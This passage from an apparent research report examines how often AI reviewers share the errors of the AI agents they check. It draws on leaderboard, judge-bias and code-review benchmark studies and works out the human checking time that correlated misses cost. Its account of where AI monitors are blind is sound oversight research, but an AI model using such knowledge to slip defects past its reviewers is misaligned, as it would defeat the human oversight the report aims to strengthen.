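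Some tasks are hard for almost anyone. A change that involves several interacting systems is easy to get wrong and hard to check, whoever built the models, so switching to another reviewer may help only a little. Correlated errors do less harm if people know where they cluster, because a person can spend more time checking those tasks. In the worked example, 36% of hard drafts still have a defect after AI review, compared with 1% of easy ones. If a person can tell the two kinds apart, and defects take equally long to find in both, the best checking times are 18.7 minutes for a hard draft and less than a minute for an easy one. The average is then 4.4 minutes, compared with 11.2 if every draft gets the same check, and no more defects escape.

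Two models may also share a misconception because they learned from much of the same text and code. A task that is easy for a person may then be hard for both models. In a possible example from Ron and colleagues, the program had to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one is sometimes enough. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents. The experiment can't show whether it came from shared training or is an easy mistake for anyone to make. The second explanation is plausible because Knight and Leveson's students also shared mistakes in geometry.

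The third reason is that the agent and the reviewer may rely on the same wrong information. Suppose the written request for the login change gives the wrong expiry time. The agent follows it exactly, and the reviewer compares the code with the request and finds no fault. Even a reviewer that comes from a different developer and is excellent at finding bugs will almost certainly miss this defect. If an agent bases a report on an outdated web page and the fact-checking model consults the same page, it will miss the error too. The remedy is to give the reviewer another source of information, such as the customer's original complaint, or to ask someone who knows what the customer wanted.

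Showing the reviewer the agent's explanation of its work also adds shared context. A persuasive but wrong explanation could lead the reviewer to accept a defect it would otherwise catch. The formula above doesn't cover this, because it assumes the agent and the reviewer err independently on any one task.

### Adding more reviewers

An organisation might try to make up for correlated errors by using several AI reviewers. Suppose n reviewers each give a draft a score, and the organisation takes the average. If every score has variance v and every pair of scores has correlation rho, the variance of the average is

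v × (1 + (n − 1)rho) ÷ n

The average of N independent scores has variance v ÷ N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers, which is how many independent reviewers would give an equally precise average:

N = n/(1 + (n − 1)rho)

As the number of reviewers, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent reviewers, N, approaches 1/rho, where rho is the correlation between the reviewers' errors. With a correlation of 0.25, ten reviewers are equivalent to about three independent ones, and no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than four.

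The formula assumes that all the reviewers are equally good, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the organisation averages their scores. If the organisation acts on their flags instead, the number of escaped defects also depends on how many flags it takes to stop a draft. The table adds reviewers to the worked example, each with the same miss rates (10% on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones). They err independently on any one task, but their misses have a correlation of 0.25 across all tasks.

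| Reviewers | Effective number | Escapes predicted by independence, if one flag is enough | Actual escapes, if one flag is enough | Actual escapes, if a majority must flag |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.16% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.006% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

If one flag is enough to stop a draft, extra reviewers keep helping, but far less than they would if their errors were independent. On hard tasks, each extra reviewer catches 40% of the remaining defects but also adds its own false alarms. If five reviewers each raise a different false alarm on every draft, and each alarm takes 1.5 minutes to dismiss, that adds 7.5 minutes per draft. Extra reviewers don't help with a defect that all of them are certain to miss, which might happen if they all rely on the same wrong specification.

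Requiring a majority reduces false alarms, but here it makes the extra reviewers useless. Each reviewer misses 60% of defects on hard tasks, so a majority will usually miss any given defect. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in N-version programming, where adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that more than half of all programs would get wrong. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together. The correlation in the table is the same throughout, yet the results differ greatly, which supports their doubt.

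### Measuring independence

Standards for critical software try to make checking independent by separating the checkers from the developers. Ghanem cites IEEE 1012, which requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model, or models trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem therefore argues that an organisation should measure the independence of each pair of author and checker rather than infer it from who employs them or which company sold the model.

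The proposed measure is the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own defects divided by its miss rate on defects from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's errors are independent of the agent's, and a higher ratio means the reviewer and agent tend to fail together. In the worked example the ratio is 40% ÷ 20%, or 2. A person who assumes independence will over-trust the work by the same factor, so the ratio can be converted into lost time. With the same figures as before, a ratio of 1.2 would lose about five seconds per draft and a ratio of 4 would lose about eight minutes.

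To measure the ratio, an organisation needs work with known defects, some made by the agent and some planted independently. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of defect, and again whenever either model changes. This takes a lot of human work. In the example, auditors would have to check 200 tasks thoroughly to find about 40 of the agent's defects. If the reviewer missed 40% of those, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%.

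Buying the reviewer from a different company is easier, but Ghanem argues that it removes only some of the overlap. The two models may still share training data, tools and prompts, and they may check the work against the same specification. Conventional tools such as static analysers, which search code by fixed rules, don't share a language model's misconceptions. But they find only the kinds of defect their designers anticipated, and they can't detect when the specification itself is wrong.

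One objection is that people share errors too. They learn from the same textbooks, and Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without any AI. If this undermines AI reviewers, it should undermine human reviewers as well. Ghanem replies that the check depends on whether the human checker finds the same things difficult as the AI author, and that their errors should overlap less because people and models learn in such different ways. As evidence, Ghanem cites work on images altered to fool image-recognition systems. These images mislead people only slightly, and only when people have very little time to look, but looking at them is very different from reviewing code or reports. Ghanem reports no new experiments and treats the independence of any particular person from any particular model as something to measure. The reply is weakest for hard tasks, which are likely to be hard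 for people too.

A person's independence also depends on how the organisation arranges the review. Someone who reads the AI reviewer's verdict first may adopt its assumptions and miss the same defects. Ghanem recommends that people record their own judgement before they see the verdict. This may protect their independence, but it means they can't use the verdict to decide how long to check, which accounts for most of the time saved in the cost model.

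## Experiments on how often models miss each other's mistakes

An AI reviewer is least useful when it misses the mistakes that the model it reviews tends to make. Only experiments can show how often that happens. The largest source of data is public leaderboards, where hundreds of models have answered the same questions.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The data came from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

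On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

These figures apply directly to a reviewer that checks an answer by working it out again, because such a reviewer accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If the reviewer also fails on half of the questions that the authoring model got wrong, it would accept 30% of the wrong answers at 60% agreement and about 17% at 33% agreement.

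Choosing a reviewer from another developer removes only a little of this overlap. On Hugging Face, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs did, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often.

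Models sold under different brands may be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

The researchers also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it often overrated models from its own developer the most. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had erred. In a review workflow, overrating lets defects through and underrating raises false alarms.

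Strong models may agree on wrong answers because some wrong options are closer to the truth than others. A model that knows enough to rule out the implausible options will often choose the same plausible wrong answer as other strong models. The agreement measure treats all wrong options alike, so it can't separate this effect from a misconception that the models picked up from shared training data.

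### Allowing for accuracy

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

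Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are both torn between the same two options count as similar even if their final choices differ. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models are right with probabilities a and b, and each question has m options, it is

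a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models choose the same option on 70% of ten-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, they would agree on 64% by chance, and their CAPA is 0.16. If each is 60% accurate, they would agree on 38% by chance, and their CAPA is 0.52. The less accurate pair must share many wrong answers to reach 70% agreement.

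Earlier work had shown that models favour their own text, and a common response was to bar a model from judging itself. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study whether judges also favour models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key, and measured similarity separately on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate.

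The same paper compared 130 models of varying ability. More capable models had higher CAPA scores with models of similar ability, even though the comparison excluded pairs from the same developer. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The cause is still unclear. Nobody has shown that making a model less similar to its judge would lower the scores the judge gives it, since testing this would require changing the similarity without changing the model's ability.

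### Tasks without answer options

Multiple-choice tests can show that models share knowledge and misconceptions, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that spends an hour changing a dozen files. An agent can go wrong in far more ways than the three or nine wrong options on a test question, so two agents that both fail may well fail differently, and either might notice the other's mistake. A reviewer can also spot a contradiction in a document without being able to write a correct one. For both reasons, leaderboard results could overstate how often models would miss each other's mistakes.

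Multiple-choice questions could also understate how often models fail together, because a model can guess the right option. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a large pool fails on the same question. When 67 models answered maths problems in their own words, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Every model also failed on 7.9% of a set of coding tasks. On graduate-level science questions, shared failures were frequent only when the models had to write out their answers, and then all of them failed on 12.7%. The maths figure rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise correlations miss a small set of tasks that every model fails, and adding reviewers won't help with those.

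Models' errors were also highly correlated on two other tasks that were not multiple-choice. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other studies that used different questions, so the gap may not be that large. Any two sensible forecasters will also err together when something unlikely happens.

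Most of these models are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

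Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good judges will all appear to be wrong on a mislabelled pair. Suppose two judges each have a measured error rate of 8%. If 3% of the labels were wrong, the judges' errors would show a correlation of about 0.3 even if they were otherwise independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong far more often, so bad labels would affect their correlation less.

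### Checking one's own work and other models' work

The studies described so far compare models doing the same job. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup closer to AI review, in which one model produces an answer and another decides whether to accept it. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, from sudoku to social science. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families.

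Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

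Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own in wording and content, even when those models came from a different family.

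Self-checking may give poor results partly because strong models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". Qwen3 models used them in 96% of answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models used them in 1–2%. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, possibly because they had already corrected the mistakes they could recognise, leaving those they tend to miss.

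One weakness of the cross-family comparison is that a strong model checking other families reviews many answers from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult maths, supports this explanation. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the stronger models. GPT-5 was worse at finding Gemini's errors than its own.

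How much checking helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that it helped most with logic puzzles and maths, where a checker can test a proposed solution step by step. It helped least with factual questions, because confirming a fact, such as a date, takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Claude and GPT review each other's code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer, including each model with itself, on 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. The writer produced a program, and the reviewer read it and returned a final version without being able to run the code. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

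| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own failures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't find its own mistakes. Claude fixed five more of them, but that difference on 33 programs is weak evidence that a reviewer from another model family does better. On Claude's programs, each reviewer fixed three, but GPT-5.5 did far more damage.

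The reviewer's ability relative to the author's explains these results better than model family does. The paper cites earlier experiments by Olausson and colleagues on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, in which the gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code. Claude was the better programmer here. Without a reviewer, it solved 106 problems and cost about half as much as having it review GPT-5.5's work.

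Still, the problems GPT-5.5 failed seem to have been harder than average for Claude too. Working alone, Claude failed on 9% of all the problems, but it left 21% of GPT-5.5's failing programs unrepaired. The comparison is rough because repairing a program is different from writing one.

The broken programs matter because the cost model in the earlier section assumes that repairs are correct. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a median with a new one that failed. The instructions may have encouraged this by requiring every reviewer to return a complete program. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the program needs any change.

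With the cost model's example figures, where a defect takes five minutes to find on average, Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs would cut the optimal human checking time by 5.1 minutes per program. GPT-5.5's review of its own programs would cut it by 3.0 minutes. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs doubles the number of faulty ones, so a person would have to check each program for 3.5 minutes longer to let through no more defects than without the review. A person who assumed that the second model could only help would spend less time checking.

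### Does another family find different defects?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on the same 30 pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in several ways, and so did models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives averages for six of the ten review arrangements.

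| Reviewer | Material it received | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude, same conversation | Request, conversation and work | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | Request, conversation and work | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 24% | 34% |

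GPT-5.4 caught the most errors, but on a score that combines catch rate and precision, the difference from a new Claude session was not statistically significant. The smaller Gemini model caught fewer errors than Claude did, despite being from a different model family.

The main result is that two new Claude sessions together found 43% of the planted errors, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session together found 57%. The two models still tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors in that run, but 69% of those that Claude had missed. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 64% of the errors.

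GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model. On the pieces where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 sessions found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment has other weaknesses. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It counted any comment on a real but unplanted defect as a false alarm, so true precision was probably higher. The material was in Korean, while many of the Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have failed to match some of Claude's correct comments. The results also depend on which runs are used, because the three sets of new Claude sessions caught 56, 37 and 29 errors. The experiment can't show the conditional miss rate, because that depends on the mistakes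 Claude makes on its own, and these errors were planted.

Reviewers from other families also raised false alarms of their own. About 9% of these false alarms appeared to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that a tool or feature in the work didn't exist. An engineer can dismiss such a comment quickly if they know the tool, but otherwise has to look it up.

Hossain and colleagues found that pairing a strong model with a weak one reduced the correlation between their errors more than pairing models from different developers did. Errors by leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, the average was only 0.07. But adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%, while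 the three best judges alone scored 93.3%. A weak reviewer may make different mistakes from a strong one, but it makes more mistakes overall, and people have to deal with the extra flags.

### A fresh session

Song cites an early paper on self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), which found that asking a model to reconsider its answers without outside feedback made them worse. One explanation is that a model may favor its earlier reasoning when that reasoning is still in the conversation. If so, it would do better in a fresh session containing only the finished work.

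*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors but often didn't use it when the text appeared to be their own.

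That result probably overstates the benefit of a fresh session, because most of the test errors were not the model's own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Moving the work to a new session therefore helps when a model can recognise an error but doesn't correct it in its own output. It does little about errors that come from gaps or mistakes in the model's knowledge, which the model is likely to both make in its own work and miss in review.

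Song's experiments had similar results. The earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported that reviews in a new session beat reviews in the same conversation. After Song excluded one set of reviews of doubtful origin, the advantage on the combined score shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. The findings of new-session and same-conversation reviews overlapped by 60%, about as much as the findings of two reviews done in the same way. GPT-5.4's findings overlapped with Claude's by only 46%. A new session may improve precision, but there is little sign that it lowers correlation.

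### Hiding information from the reviewer

An organisation can also withhold the author's account of the work, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't sway the reviewer. There is little direct evidence that this helps. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier reviewers' conclusions and simply endorsed them. The main experiment instead tested hiding the original request, which made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's combined score and raised the two Gemini models' scores by 2 to 3 points. Song did not test whether those gains were more than chance.

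Hiding the request from the reviewer has an obvious drawback. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can compare the code only with itself, not with what the customer wanted. It adds that two models from the same family will then miss nearly the same defects, so the second contributes almost nothing. GPT-5.5's success in repairing its own programs is evidence against this second claim, although the reviewer in that experiment did see the problem statement. Song's result is consistent with the first claim, because many of the planted errors, such as an internal contradiction, are visible in the work itself. A reviewer would need the request to notice a feature that works perfectly but isn't what anyone asked for.

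The safest arrangement is therefore to show the reviewer the request but not the author's argument that the work fulfils it. None of these experiments tests that combination on its own.

### More passes and stricter instructions

In Song's experiment, a second review in the same conversation had a lower catch rate and lower precision than the first. In an earlier report on repeated review, Song found 62% more false alarms and no gain in catches. A reviewer that has already reported the faults it can see may fill a second report with doubtful ones.

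Separate passes avoid that problem, but they still tend to miss the same mistakes because they use the same model. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the prompt style didn't help either. Among the ten weaker judges in the main experiment, the errors of two judges given the same style of prompt were no more correlated on the main dataset than those of two judges given different styles.

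Telling a reviewer to be more thorough can make its reviews worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often or defend wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations. The reviewer would then raise more flags, but its errors would be just as similar to those of the model that wrote the code.

### Evidence from outside the model

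A reviewer that runs the code can catch a mistake even when both models are sure the program is right, because the program will still crash or return the wrong total. Xiang and colleagues barred their reviewers from running anything, and they note that their results probably understate what a reviewer with a test environment could do. Even a few sample inputs might have revealed some of the 13 cases in which GPT-5.5 broke a working program.

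Such evidence should lower correlation rather than just add flags, but only for faults that the tests cover. If the authoring model writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both the code and the tests, and the tests will still pass. A formal proof checker, which confirms by fixed rules that each step of a proof follows, has a similar limit. It can establish that a program meets a stated property, but someone still has to decide whether that property is the right one. In both cases, a person reads the tests or the stated property instead of the code, which saves time only if they are shorter or easier to understand.

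### Errors that don't repeat

A second look is worth more if a model's errors are random than if it makes the same ones every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how random the errors are by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The tasks included multiple-choice questions and SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real software and unit tests score the result.

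Variance accounted for a larger share of error when a model reasoned longer or an agent took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held within the same task, where attempts with more steps than usual were more erratic than short ones.

Suppose a reviewer compares two attempts at each task by an agent that fails on 20% of its attempts. If the agent always fails on the same fifth of tasks, the second attempt will repeat every failure, and the comparison won't reveal any of them. If it instead fails half the time on two-fifths of tasks, the second attempt will get half of the failed tasks right. The two attempts will disagree on 20% of tasks, and the first will be wrong in half of those cases, so flagging disagreements would give a catch rate and a precision of 50% each. Real attempts also differ in harmless ways, which would lower the precision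 unless a test can tell whether a difference matters.

As this reasoning predicts, averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change bias. This suggests that repeated review helps with random slips but not with a fixed misconception.

Whether newer models err more randomly is less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared sizes within the Qwen3 family and found that larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as random as those of smaller models, or more random. The leading models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. Hossain and colleagues tested much newer judges, which still erred together, but on short comparisons rather than long tasks. Both findings could hold if models share misconceptions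 on short questions but make more scattered errors over hundreds of steps. In that case, leaderboards would overstate how much an AI reviewer's misses overlap with an agent's errors on long tasks. Testing this would require running several different agents repeatedly on the same long tasks and having reviewers look for the faults the agents actually made.

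## Benchmark tests of AI code reviewers

Many of the experiments so far used exam-style questions or planted errors, but code-review benchmarks mostly use changes from real software projects. An AI reviewer reads a pull request and writes comments, and a grader compares them with an answer key that lists one or more defects in the change. The score depends heavily on the key and the grader. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had a catch rate of 56% and a precision of 62% on MCR-Bench. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a catch rate of 33% and a precision of 5% for the same model's best setup.

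### Where the answer key comes from

The simplest answer key is the list of comments that people made when they reviewed the change. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of key for the c-CRAB benchmark. The researchers started with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and kept 234 comments on 184 of them. They kept a comment only if a model could turn it into a test of the code, and a coding agent that saw the comment could then fix the code and pass the test.

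Human reviewers score 100% on the c-CRAB benchmark by construction, because the answer key contains only what they noticed. The AI tools scored between 20% and 32%, but the gap doesn't show that people are better reviewers, since defects that people overlooked aren't in the key. With a key like this, valid new findings also count as false alarms. The AI tools passed one test for every 15 comments they wrote, yet two annotators who read 92 of those comments judged 84% of them useful.

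*AACR-Bench* (2026) suggests how incomplete an answer key built from the original review comments can be. Experts checked further findings from AI models and added the valid ones to the key, which increased the number of issues it covered by 285%. The original comments would make up only about a quarter of the enlarged key, which still leaves out anything that both the people and the models missed.

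Other benchmarks use bugs that were discovered later. For CR-Bench, Pereira and colleagues took reported and fixed bugs from open-source projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI reviewers check that pull request. This answer key has the opposite bias, because the original reviewers missed every bug in it and would score zero. The key lists only one bug for each of the 174 pull requests in the main test set, so a correct comment about a second bug lowers the reviewer's precision. Pereira and colleagues also used a language model to select the bugs that a reviewer could reasonably have caught, and it may have discarded some that a person would have found.

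The CRBugBench benchmark, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), includes 1,000 open-source tasks. Half involve bugs that a human reviewer caught before the merge, and half involve bugs that people discovered afterwards. Another 800 tasks come from two proprietary codebases at one large company.

Researchers can also plant defects in code, so that they know exactly where each one is. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) describes a dataset of small Java and Python programs made this way. However, planted defects may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

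*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as correct if the developer then changed the code to address it, which made it possible to cover more than 500,000 pull requests. However, this method counts a correct comment as wrong if the developer puts off the fix, and it leaves out defects that nobody noticed. The paper also tested the tools on 50 pull requests against a key of 136 issues chosen by experts. The key was incomplete, omitting 41 concerns that at least three unrelated tools had each raised. Every tool missed the same six listed issues, four of which were minor points of style. The two methods ranked eleven tools in a similar order for precision, but their rankings on a score combining precision and catch rate were unrelated. Two of the paper's authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.

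### How the grader decides

In c-CRAB, a coding agent revises the change by following the AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes the test. However, 82% of the tests check the text of the code rather than its behaviour, so they may reject a good fix that takes a different form. In one case, a human reviewer had asked for a text field of unlimited length instead of one limited to 200 characters. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400, and failed the test. The rejection was arguably correct, because a higher limit only postpones the problem, but the comment would still have alerted a person to it.

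Most of the other benchmarks use language models as graders. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) had three models grade the same comments. GPT-5.4 judged 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 36.6% useful. The graders agreed much more closely on whether the comments identified the known bug, with catch rates between 21% and 26%. People also disagree about which comments are useful. When three developers sorted 60 comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, each pair chose the same label 48–75% of the time.

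*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule in SecPRBench, a set of 265 changes involving security flaws in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A comment counts as a catch only if it explains the cause of the flaw. In 68% of misses, the AI reviewer had commented on a file containing the flaw but given the wrong explanation. A grader that checked only the location would have counted these as catches. A person might follow such a comment to the real flaw, or might notice the wrong explanation and dismiss it.

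### Early scores and newer models

In March 2026, Claude Code was the best tool on c-CRAB, passing 32.1% of the tests. The best setup on CR-Bench that month had GPT-5.2 criticise and revise its own review, and it caught 32.76% of the known bugs. Both figures are now out of date.

CRBugBench shows progress more clearly because it tested several generations of models on the same tasks. The top five comments from Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, caught 47.7% of the bugs, and those from Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% in July. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that people found only after the merge. SecPRBench includes newer models, such as GPT-6 sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models it tested caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and the best four each caught about three-quarters.

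*CR-Bench-v2* still reports a best catch rate of about 33%. Its best results come from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which had no tools and couldn't run the code, so the rate doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

High scores on public code may not carry over to a company's own code. Models performed up to 25.5% worse on the proprietary tasks in CRBugBench than on the public ones. They may have seen some of the public code in training, but the bugs also differed. Only 23% of the proprietary bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of the public ones, and this difference explained about a fifth of the performance gap.

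These scores also don't measure how often reviewers miss defects in an agent's work, because the changes come from projects' histories and many predate coding agents. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) describes a test on agents' own work. Models wrote patches for 12 GitHub issues, models from other companies reviewed them, and the model that wrote each patch decided what to change. In the 40 runs that finished, the review never changed whether a patch passed the hidden tests. The test covered too few issues to rule out a modest benefit.

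### How much the tools overlap

The four tools tested on c-CRAB differed in how much they wrote and how many tests they passed:

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |

At least one of the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. If their failures were independent, all four would fail 0.679 × 0.752 × 0.769 × 0.799, or 31.4%, of the tests, and at least one would pass the other 68.6%. Even two independent tools of average ability would together pass slightly more tests than the four did. Claude Code failed 159 tests, and the other three tools together passed only 14% of those. They would have passed 54% if failures were independent.

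This doesn't prove that the tools share misconceptions. Some tests may have been impossible for any of them to pass, because the tests depend on a project's unwritten conventions or accept only one form of fix. If 57.5% of the tests were impossible and the tools missed the rest independently, they would together pass the same 41.5%. Missing unwritten conventions would be a real weakness that adding more tools can't fix, but if the tests are too strict, the tools are better than their scores suggest.

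Newer models also miss some of the same flaws. All eight models tested on SecPRBench missed 23 of its 265 flaws. If misses were independent, four models that each missed a quarter of the flaws would have only about one missed flaw in common.

Merging reviews brought only small gains on CRBugBench. The top five comments from GPT-5.6 sol caught 57.3% of the bugs. When an agent merged three of the model's reviews into one, the figure rose to 60.8%. Merging reviews from three different models, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, gave 59.8%. The merging agent may have discarded some valid findings, so these gains could understate how much the models complement each other.

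On CRBugBench, Opus 5 caught 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those discovered after the merge. The bugs that people missed were therefore harder for the model too. Yang, He and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, although that figure depends on the benchmark's even split between bugs caught in review and bugs discovered later.

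### Minutes of reading per bug

The best setup on CR-Bench had a precision of 5.10%, so a developer would read about 20 comments for each known bug it found. Reading them would take 29 minutes at 1.5 minutes per comment, the cost model's figure for dismissing a false alarm, or 98 minutes at five minutes per comment.

The grader judged 66% of the comments useful, either for identifying the known bug or for making another valid point. For each known bug, there were about 12 other valid comments and between six and seven worthless ones. The worthless comments account for 10 of the 29 minutes. The 12 valid ones take another 18 minutes, and whether they are worth that time depends on how many concern real defects rather than small improvements.

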